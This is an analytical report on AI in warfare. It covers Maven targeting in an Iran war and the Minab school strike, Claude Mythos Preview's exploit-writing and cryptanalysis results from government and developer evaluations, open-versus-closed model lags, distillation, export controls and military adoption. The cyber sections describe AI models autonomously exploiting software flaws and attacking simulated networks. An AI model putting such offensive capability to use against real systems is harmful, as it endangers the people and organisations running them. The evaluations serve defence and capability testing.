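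The best-known figures for Maven's speed come from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which quotes an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The official said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The agency, which analyses imagery for the American government, built Maven's computer-vision models, so it had an interest in reporting large gains.

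These figures can be compared with those from the Iran war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a CSIS estimate of the pace of strikes after three weeks.

| | Targets a day | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing before computer vision | under 100 | unnamed agency official |
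| Processing with computer vision | 1,000 | same official |
| Processing with Claude added | 5,000 | same official |
| Struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war | over 1,000 | media reports |
| Struck after three weeks | 300 to 500 | CSIS |
| Struck on average over 38 days | about 340 | White House total, divided by 38 |

At 5,000 targets a day, Maven could have processed 190,000 in 38 days. American forces struck about 7% of that number, an average well below the 1,000 a day that computer vision alone was supposed to allow. The further fivefold gain from Claude may therefore have added few strikes after the opening days, when the supply of aircraft, bombs and worthwhile targets would have limited the pace.

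Maven may have helped in other ways. Staff who can examine 5,000 candidate targets can discard the poor ones and attack the best 340, and a faster system catches more launchers before they move. Neither benefit would show in the total number of targets struck. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war. Officials disclosed that Pentagon users went through 20 billion tokens a day, according to Breaking Defense, but this measures only how much they used the models.

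### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war in Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

American military investigators soon provisionally concluded that a US Tomahawk missile had hit the school, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reports. By 2026 the school had its own website.

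The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, explains how the mistake lasted so long. An intelligence analyst noticed the change at the site in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the military's official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but no one updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. It is unclear whether Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, carried out an optional check on the underlying intelligence before the strike.

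Later reporting suggests that people, as well as databases, were at fault. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Egypt Independent reports that an independent inquiry delivered its findings to Central Command in April. As of early July, the administration had not published formal findings or directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026).

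AI's role in the strike is unresolved. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The known failures, an outdated entry and missing checks, could have led to the same strike even if it had been planned on paper. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, a judgment that applies whether or not software proposed the target.

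Speed can still make this kind of error more common. If 1 entry in 200 is dangerously out of date, 100 unchecked strikes have about a 39% chance of including at least one such error, and 1,000 will include five on average. Faster processing also leaves less time to check each target. A cell of 20 people working 12-hour shifts has 14,400 minutes a day, which is 144 minutes for each of 100 targets, 14 for each of 1,000, and less than 3 for each of 5,000.

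The remedy might also involve AI. Some targeting specialists want software that compares the database with public sources such as Google Maps and flags conflicts for a person to examine. Checking the old entries this way before the war might well have identified a school that had a website, but it would not have increased the number of targets processed a day.

### Thirteen thousand strikes and a closed strait

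Iran kept fighting back despite the bombing. Between 28 February and 8 April it launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, or about 170 a day, according to Scharre's article in Foreign Affairs. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven American service members. These attacks do not fit a claim made around that time by a speaker at a Palantir event, that a system which cuts targeting from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

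The fighting over the Strait of Hormuz shows that destroying targets does not always achieve the aim of an attack. About a fifth of the world's oil and gas passed through the strait before the war. Al-Monitor's *Strait of Hormuz clear of Iran navy ships, US commander says* (2026) reports that a senior American commander declared the area clear of Iranian navy ships early in March. Yet Iran could still threaten merchant ships without a fleet. If an attacker destroys 950 of a country's 1,000 coastal launchers, the remaining 50 may be enough to keep tankers in port.

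Fighting resumed after the April ceasefire and again after a truce in June. On 13 July President Trump announced he was reinstating a blockade of Iran, while the United States and Iran both said they controlled the Strait of Hormuz, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By 16 July a week of mutual attacks had largely undone the June truce, according to The Straits Times' *Iran US conflict escalates, Strait of Hormuz impacted* (2026).

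In late August the strait was still largely shut, and Iran was negotiating an agreement with Oman. Iran's deputy foreign minister said the agreement would bar military vessels from passing through (Fortune, 2026). On 30 August American forces struck rocket launchers on the strait, their first military action in a month, and Iran vowed to retaliate, according to Associated Press' *U.S. strikes Iranian rocket launchers on the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Six months after a campaign that its planners had expected AI to speed up, the two sides were still fighting over the strait.

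### How much did AI contribute?

Measuring AI's contribution to a war would require knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Comparisons with earlier wars are a weak substitute because the weapons, opponents and orders changed along with the software. Most of the numbers also come from parties with a stake in them: Ukrainian manufacturers, Palantir and Pentagon officials on one side, and critics of the war or of the companies on the other. The Brennan Center, an American legal and policy institute, notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

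There is a good case that AI helped a great deal. In an exercise, twenty people did the work of a 2,000-strong targeting cell, and American forces later struck more than 1,000 targets in a day, ten times as many as was possible before Maven, according to Mande and Allen. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that AI helped the Pentagon combine intelligence, prioritize targets and assemble strike packages. In Ukraine, pilots and manufacturers who disagree about much else agree that guided drones hit far more often. Even if the true improvement is half what they say, few other $300 purchases would do as much for a drone unit. A slower campaign might have left Iran with more missiles and killed more Americans, so the failure to force Iran to give in does not show that AI failed.

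The opposing argument is that the United States would have controlled the skies over Iran without AI. It had far more and better aircraft, and it had bombed weaker countries on a huge scale before. Steckler points to Vietnam, where the number of attack sorties, in the hundreds of thousands, was a notoriously poor measure of success. He concludes that AI made the strikes on Iran faster and more numerous but did not bring strategic success or change how America fights. On this view, Maven made the military better at striking targets, which it already did well, but the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for reasons that no targeting system could address.

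Both cases can be right, because the first is mostly about tasks and the second is about the result. The evidence for an advantage in tasks is strong but imprecise. AI clearly saves analysts' time and helps drones operate despite jamming, but nobody outside the armed forces can say whether the gain is twofold or tenfold. An operational advantage over Iran is plausible, though AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of American airpower in general. There is no sign that AI changed the political result.

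The Iran campaign, like the battle of 73 Easting that Biddle simulated, is a poor guide to a war between equals. Russia and Ukraine are more evenly matched, but they adopted machine vision at about the same time, so their war cannot show how much a long lead in that technology would have helped.

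## Cyber tests: military ability in models built for general use

In the Iran war, the supply of aircraft, bombs and worthwhile targets probably limited what faster targeting software could add. A cyberattack faces fewer such limits, because the weapon and the target are both software. Once a model has written a program that breaks into an enemy's supply network, it has done much of the work, and nobody has to build a vehicle, fit a sensor or run a factory for the program to take effect.

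Domain shift is also a smaller problem. A tank looks different in the rain, but a given version of a web browser is the same on a laboratory computer as in a foreign ministry. Grossman and Goldman explain that models learned to write code so well because there is a lot of it online and a computer can check whether it works. Almost the same explanation applies to finding flaws in code. Armed forces can also adopt such models quickly. The US Navy needed about 15 years to integrate radio, whereas the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the American government, reportedly started using Anthropic's model Mythos in the month the company announced it.

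### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an outsider could misuse, and an exploit is a program that misuses it. Until early 2026, language models were much better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, could do both.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the model's developers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) report that it found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that uncovered it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

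The company could describe very few of these flaws because more than 99% had not yet been fixed. It hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The thousands of serious flaws the model reported are therefore unlikely to be mostly false alarms.

Other groups supplied harder tests. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran the model on two collections of known flaws that university researchers had assembled. The British government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker has to take over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours, and it reports the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

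| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Flaws fully exploited, out of 41 in the engine behind the Chrome browser | 0 | 21 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Flaws exploited within two hours, out of 898 in widely used software | 15 | 157 | Cheng and colleagues |
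| Average steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 16 | 22 | AI Security Institute |

Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's previous best model and only a few months old. In the first three tests, the models started with the location of the flaw, which made the task easier. Exploiting known flaws is still a useful military skill, because many organisations are slow to install fixes.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole network attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version had failed every time.

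These networks were easier targets than a defence ministry's would be, because nobody was monitoring them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### HAWK

The model also found a weakness in the mathematics of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check that a message or software update really comes from its supposed sender. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. It was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had survived two years of expert review.

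Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) recounts that Mythos Preview found, developed and checked a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in computing charges. The person supervising it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The attack roughly halves the scheme's effective key length. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸:

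*reduction in work = 2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶, or about 67 million times*

Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to break. Doubling the key length would restore the intended security but remove much of the scheme's appeal. No deployed system used HAWK, which Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes as experimental. People have found flaws late in such competitions before. SIKE, an earlier candidate, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. The HAWK discovery was new in how little time, money and specialist knowledge it took.

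Checking an attack can take longer than finding it. The attack on HAWK was easy to check because the researchers could run it and see that it worked. In the same project, Mythos Preview spent a week improving a theoretical attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was right. A state with such a model could accumulate possible weaknesses faster than its cryptographers can confirm them.

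### Can a developer leave the military part out?

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The model may still have trained on security material, or on ordinary programming exercises that involve finding bugs. But their account fits the HAWK result, which seems to come from the same mathematical skill that had let Anthropic's models settle open problems in algebra.

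Moonshot, a Chinese developer, came close to testing the claim directly. Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
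|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, trained without it | 81% |

The model trained with the material scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor. Removing the material lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the gain. The rest must have come from something else, most plausibly better programming and reasoning. The removal mattered more than the drop in score suggests, because it doubled the model's failures from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, and the tasks it lost may be the hardest and most dangerous. But the model still solves four-fifths of the tasks, so it has kept most of the military ability.

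A deeper cut would probably damage the product, because programmers want a model that can read unfamiliar code and find its flaws, and attackers need the same skill. One company's restraint would also achieve little when others release similar models. Moonshot reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%.

Developers can instead control who uses the ability. A company that runs its model on its own computers can block dangerous requests from the public and relax the blocks for trusted customers. This control is much weaker for open-weight models, which an army can download and fine-tune on whatever material the developer left out. It also doesn't limit the developer's own government if the company chooses to cooperate.

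### What a head start is good for

Anthropic used its lead mainly for defence. It kept Mythos Preview from general release and started Project Glasswing, which gave access to the model to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in free use.

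The benefit depends on how long repairs take:

*flaws closed in time = flaws found per month × (length of lead − time to repair and install)*

Suppose the partners find 500 serious flaws a month, and each repair takes four months to develop and install everywhere. With a ten-month lead, they fix 3,000 flaws in time. With a five-month lead, they fix only 500, so halving the lead removes five-sixths of the benefit. The numbers are invented, but repair was clearly the slow part, since fewer than 1% of the flaws had a complete repair when the project began.

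The lead was also short. In April, OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for limited release (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this quality to be widely available within six to twelve months. By late August, more than 100 companies were warning that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In September, OpenAI also limited the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

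Defensive use gives one country little advantage over another. Most of the world's servers run Linux, so a repair to Linux protects Chinese ministries as well as American ones. A state that wanted to attack would keep the flaws secret, but its own hospitals and bases would stay exposed to anyone else who found the same flaws. Once it repairs a widely used program, it can exploit the flaw only against those who are slow to update.

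### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Governments face the same choice over encryption, with more at stake. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods meant to resist quantum computers.

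*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, which protects websites and online banking. But according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies thought they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power.

Two days before the statement, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA disputed these reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened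 security around their strongest models and decided not to publish their methods.

Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and the case for a pause is that it would leave fewer discoveries to steal. The companies, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, answered that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports their answer because a third laboratory could presumably do so too. A pause would help only if a rival were much more likely to steal the result than to reach it alone, but tighter security makes sense in either case.

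If only one government knew how to break a common cipher, it could read its rivals' messages, including any it had recorded years earlier. The American government gave up part of that advantage on 2 December, when the NSA publicly urged everyone to move to the post-quantum standards at once, advice that foreign governments can also follow. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 instead of several years later. Armed forces with old radios and satellites may well need longer.

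### Attackers or defenders

Like the RAND study of future warfare, Carlini and colleagues think AI could favour defenders in the long run. They cite the history of fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers became a standard tool for protecting important software, although security experts had feared they would help attackers most. Attackers may still benefit first if developers release strong models carelessly.

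*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes Drew Breunig, who thinks security is turning into a contest of spending. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview kept making progress as its computing budget grew, up to the largest amount tested. If that continues, a defender has to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Defenders can share the cost, since one repair protects every user who installs it. But the owner of an unusual system, such as a warship's control software, has nobody to share the cost with.

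The quality of each side's model matters as well as the budget. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and the defender's model finds and repairs 95. An attacker using the same model will find nothing if it misses the same five, but a better model may find them. A lead in general models therefore matters more in cyber operations than in drone guidance, where an adequate model is often enough.

Timing currently favours defenders in cryptography. After the HAWK result, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better moment for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing and adopting new standards (quoted in Willison, 2026). Defenders have more reason to worry about old software that nobody maintains.

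Easy access to expertise helps weaker states and criminals attack poorly protected targets, which supports the levelling position. Against well-protected targets, the advantage should go to whoever has the best model and the most compute, and this supports the reinforcing position.

### Isolated systems and the record so far

The political scientist Alex Weisiger thinks advanced AI would most plausibly outperform people in cyber operations, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that attackers have no reliable way around an air gap, the practice of keeping a critical system physically disconnected from outside networks. A human agent can still carry an infected device inside, but a better model does not put that person in place. Much of the argument about decisive advantage concerns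 whether such barriers would protect nuclear forces.

Weisiger also notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had the skill and a strong motive to try. He was writing in November 2025, before Mythos, and the record mostly reflects what human hackers could do. If a shortage of experts held Russia back, models that let untrained engineers produce exploits overnight could remove that limit, but if the limits were isolated equipment, alert defenders and quick repairs, better models would help less. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that the documented use of AI by state-linked groups has so far consisted of assistance with cyber operations.

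Even a successful cyberattack usually needs other forces to exploit it. Shutting down an enemy's railway signals for two days greatly helps an army that is ready to advance. If no army is ready, the enemy runs its trains late, repairs the signals and closes the flaw.

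## Measurements of the lead: how far behind rivals are and how fast armed forces adopt

An armed force gains from a head start like the one Anthropic had with Mythos only if it can use the model before other developers catch up. Several groups have measured how long developers take to catch up. How long armed forces take to adopt a new technology is harder to measure, and most of the evidence is about drones.

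### The gap between models, in days

Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights secret. The researcher takes an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and looks for the first closed model that scored at least as high:

*lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model to reach its score*

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, and for the period since January 2026 it gives four. It also reports the gap in points on its index, as 7 and then 8. Epoch AI compared the earlier 7-point gap to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those models are less than 3 points apart in the newer table. The scale must therefore have changed, so the two point figures are not comparable.

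The newest measurement, dated 3 December 2026, comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis whose scale stays the same over time. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

| Open-weight model | Country | Score | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 337 | 64 days | 93 days |
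| Amazon Ergo | United States | 323 | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi's lag grew by 29 days in 29 days, because a lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Figures for the day of release therefore show open models at their smallest lag. An army that wants weights it can keep but will not run Chinese software has to use something like Ergo, which puts it about three months further behind.

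A trend in these lags is a poor basis for a forecast. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one index and found that the gap would vanish on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin did not trust the forecast, and he found that the average lag across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months.

A lag in months can also be turned into a difference in ability. The research organisation METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, while the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months:

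*ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74*

When the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open one can therefore manage tasks of about 7 hours. If task length doubled every month, the same lag would mean that the best closed model could manage tasks 21 times as long as the best open one could. A lead of a few months is modest at the current pace but would be very large if progress became much faster.

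### Why the true gap may be larger or smaller

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measured the gap between open and closed models using 17 tests and about 110 comparisons. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. The gaps probably differ because developers of open models have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to do well on them. The analysis speculates that the gap in real work is larger still, because the big closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from customers.

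Other errors can make the lead look larger than it is. People who run private tests often run Chinese models through outside hosting firms to keep the questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to part of one supposedly private mathematics test, which may have raised the scores of closed models. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass a threshold early by luck.

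The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. An old test on which every model scores 95% shows no gap, and neither does one that every model fails. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* deals with this by dividing the history into eras and using the tests that defined the frontier in each. The estimate of 8 to 10 months is probably the better guide for military work, which looks little like a public benchmark.

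All these figures leave out models that nobody has released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private:

*gap between laboratories = public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back*

If the public lag is three months, but the leader held its model for five months before release and the follower held its model for one, the true gap is seven months. A Chinese company could also have a closed or private model better than its open-weight models, so the open-weight lag is not the same as China's lag.

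A government with early access benefits from the larger gap, as the NSA reportedly did with Mythos. Elbaum wants to make this routine. He proposes that the Pentagon place liaison staff inside AI companies, and that companies give the Pentagon exclusive use of any breakthrough for a period before its public release.

### How a lead leaks

Publication is the slowest way for knowledge of AI to reach rivals. Researchers describe their methods in papers, and competitors work out the missing details. In 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* predicted that commercial AI would develop in many countries at once, as steel and chemicals did in the late 19th century. Staff also take what they know to new employers. Steckler notes that researchers of Chinese origin increasingly choose to work in China.

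Publishing a model's weights gives anyone who downloads them the whole model. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would also have the whole model the same day. According to Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, the US government debated a ban on open models in summer 2026 and decided against it.

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model's answers and any working it shows, so a rival can copy some of the teacher's abilities without permission or a break-in. The student skips much of the expensive search for patterns in raw data because the teacher has already done it.

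Elbaum's example is a Stanford experiment from 2023, in which the student model, Alpaca, cost $600 and Meta's Llama had cost $82,000. Alpaca started from Llama's parameters and learned from the answers of an OpenAI model, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000. The comparison therefore makes distillation look cheaper than it was.

Large-scale distillation is nevertheless well documented. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all caught foreign competitors distilling their models, according to Scharre (2026). Elbaum considers distillation a major reason why the gap between the top American and Chinese models on Arena, a public leaderboard, fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. It is probably not the only reason, since Chinese laboratories also do original research. Distillation alone can bring a model close to the one it imitates, but does little to help it get ahead.

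Scharre recommends sanctioning companies that distil American models and legally protecting American firms that warn each other about distillation attempts. Keeping a model from the public also slows distillation, because outsiders can't query it. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April 2026 that the best cyber abilities of AI models at the time would be openly available within 12 to 18 months.

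### Compute and export controls

Compute spreads to rivals least easily because chips are physical goods. American companies design the leading AI chips, and the most advanced chip factories need machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Since 2022 the US government has used this position to restrict which chips and chipmaking machines China can buy.

The case for export controls rests mostly on the chips needed to run models, since an army needs them wherever it uses a model, even a copied one. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,100 gigabytes, roughly the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. A militia might manage to run one eight-chip machine, but a large army would want thousands. Scharre adds that chips are scarce, so each one that goes to China leaves one fewer for American buyers.

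The case against controls is strongest for training. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, and that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. GPT-5 came out about six months earlier and scored less than two points higher. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it is three times too high, the follower needed far less compute than the leader. Elbaum concludes that distillation makes traditional controls insufficient to keep a lead.

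Export controls also give China a reason to build its own industry. It cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, but it has made progress with older equipment. Smugglers move small chips easily, as the Nvidia processors in Russian drones show. On this evidence, the controls will not stop China from having a good AI model, but they can limit how many copies it runs.

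The rules have loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales of the H200 to China. By April the Commerce Department had licensed limited quantities, though no chips had arrived. In June Congress was considering a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access, according to the Center for a New American Security. Remote access lets a company use chips in another country's data centre over the internet without importing them.

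### Scharre's argument

Scharre argues that the United States can no longer rely on having better technology than its enemies. Early in the Cold War it used nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces in Europe. Later it had stealth aircraft, precision weapons and GPS, which helped it defeat the Iraqi army in 1991. In 2014 the Pentagon hoped that robotics and AI would provide a third such advantage.

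He thinks this hope was mistaken, because companies develop AI and sell it around the world. Chinese models are only months behind, and distillation cancels much of the American lead. Any new tool will therefore reach other armies within months, faster than the American military can reorganise around it. The advantage goes to the military that adopts a tool first, whichever country invented it.

Like Horowitz, he points to the great powers of the early 20th century, which had much the same weapons but differed greatly in how successfully they used them. He also cites Biddle's finding that in land wars between 1956 and 1992, the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart. As an example of resistance within the military, he describes how the US Navy turned its planned carrier drone into a tanker because every combat drone on deck would have displaced a crewed fighter.

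Faster adoption can outweigh a lead in invention. Suppose American laboratories lead by six months, but American forces need two years to field a new model and a rival's forces need one. The rival would then field an equivalent model six months before the United States.

| | United States | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory has the model | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| Time to field it | 24 months | 12 months |
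| Forces have the model | January 2029 | July 2028 |

If the United States has a six-month laboratory lead but takes two years to field a model, a rival that takes one year will field the same capability six months earlier. If this gap persisted with each new model, and task lengths kept doubling every 5.5 months, the rival's fielded models would handle tasks about twice as long as the American ones could. The United States could get six months ahead by fielding models in one year instead of two, or by extending its laboratory lead from 6 months to 18. Scharre wants to do both, and hopes that controls and restricted releases could extend a three-month lead to 18 months.

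The delay varies widely by use. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos within a month of its announcement, and the Pentagon replaced Claude on its classified networks in about seven months. With delays that short, a six-month lead is worth having. Scharre's argument is much stronger for drones and other equipment, which take years to field.

The best reply to Scharre draws on his own comparison of compute to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. If he is right, two countries with the same model are no more equal than two countries with the same tank blueprint, because the one with more chips can run more copies, for longer, on more problems. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) adds that closed laboratories may be able to keep improving their models with user feedback, and that their revenue pays for further investment. It describes open models as being in "a state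 of perpetual catch-up".

This reply works best for software that runs in large data centres, such as intelligence analysis and cyber operations. But an army can use a company's chips only if it has secure access to them. The Pentagon has asked for $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, which Congress had not approved by August 2026. Scharre suggests that the Pentagon should count its chips as the navy counts ships. And although the United States has an industrial advantage in chips, it is at a disadvantage in producing cheap drones.

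### Eight obstacles to adoption

The US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test, an example Steckler uses in his Carnegie study to suggest how hard it will be to change the way the military fights. He drew on his own service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with American officials, Ukrainian soldiers, manufacturers and academics. Using autonomous drones as his test case, he sorted the causes of delay into eight groups and judged how a total war against an equal opponent would affect each.

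| Obstacle | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Reasoning models run too slowly on small drones | More money and talent would help, but perhaps not with the hardest problems |
| Cultural inertia | The Army paired Shadow drones with Apache helicopters for a decade, though some units left the drones at home | Would persist at first, then give way |
| Bureaucratic processes | A flagship drone programme had to use the services' existing contracts | Would speed up quickly |
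| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Would be among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output would rise, but some parts would take years to replace |
| Testing | An uncrewed helicopter, the Fire Scout, first flew about 2013 but entered operations only in 2019 | Would speed up, with some minimum standard of safety |
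| Integration into units | In 2024 a warship's captain put off an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat | Would stay complex, however urgent the need |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited up to an hour for permission to fire in Afghanistan | Would loosen in part, but people would still approve the use of force |

Steckler's study describes the obstacles but does not estimate how many months each one adds. He says that autonomous drones are among the hardest cases. Software for a headquarters needs no factory or airspace, so it should face fewer of these delays.

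His judgement about war is plausible because an order or a vote can remove some obstacles, but others take physical work. The United States set up the War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor, but the country had already had two years to prepare. It also put the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to the enemy. Steckler expects that what the military has built and practised with before a war will matter far more than what it improvises once the war starts.

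Some delays, such as those for testing, are also worth keeping. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%. That may get weapons to units sooner, but it doesn't help if the weapons then fail. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a similar argument about countries, using scenarios rather than data. It argues that a country that handles AI accidents well could overtake the one that developed the technology first.

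### Replicator and the drone gap

The Pentagon's Replicator programme is the clearest recent case of slow adoption. It began in 2023 and aimed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

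Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed its problems on administration, which better AI would not have fixed. The program had no budget of its own, so it depended on the services' money and contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and its explosive. The drones came with no new doctrine, so units had little guidance on how to use them.

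Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000, according to Scharre. Steckler reports that Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 a day. At that rate, the Army's 50,000 would last less than six days. The Pentagon plans to spend just over $1 billion on 340,000 drones by 2027, or about $3,000 each. The Army wants at least a million by 2028.

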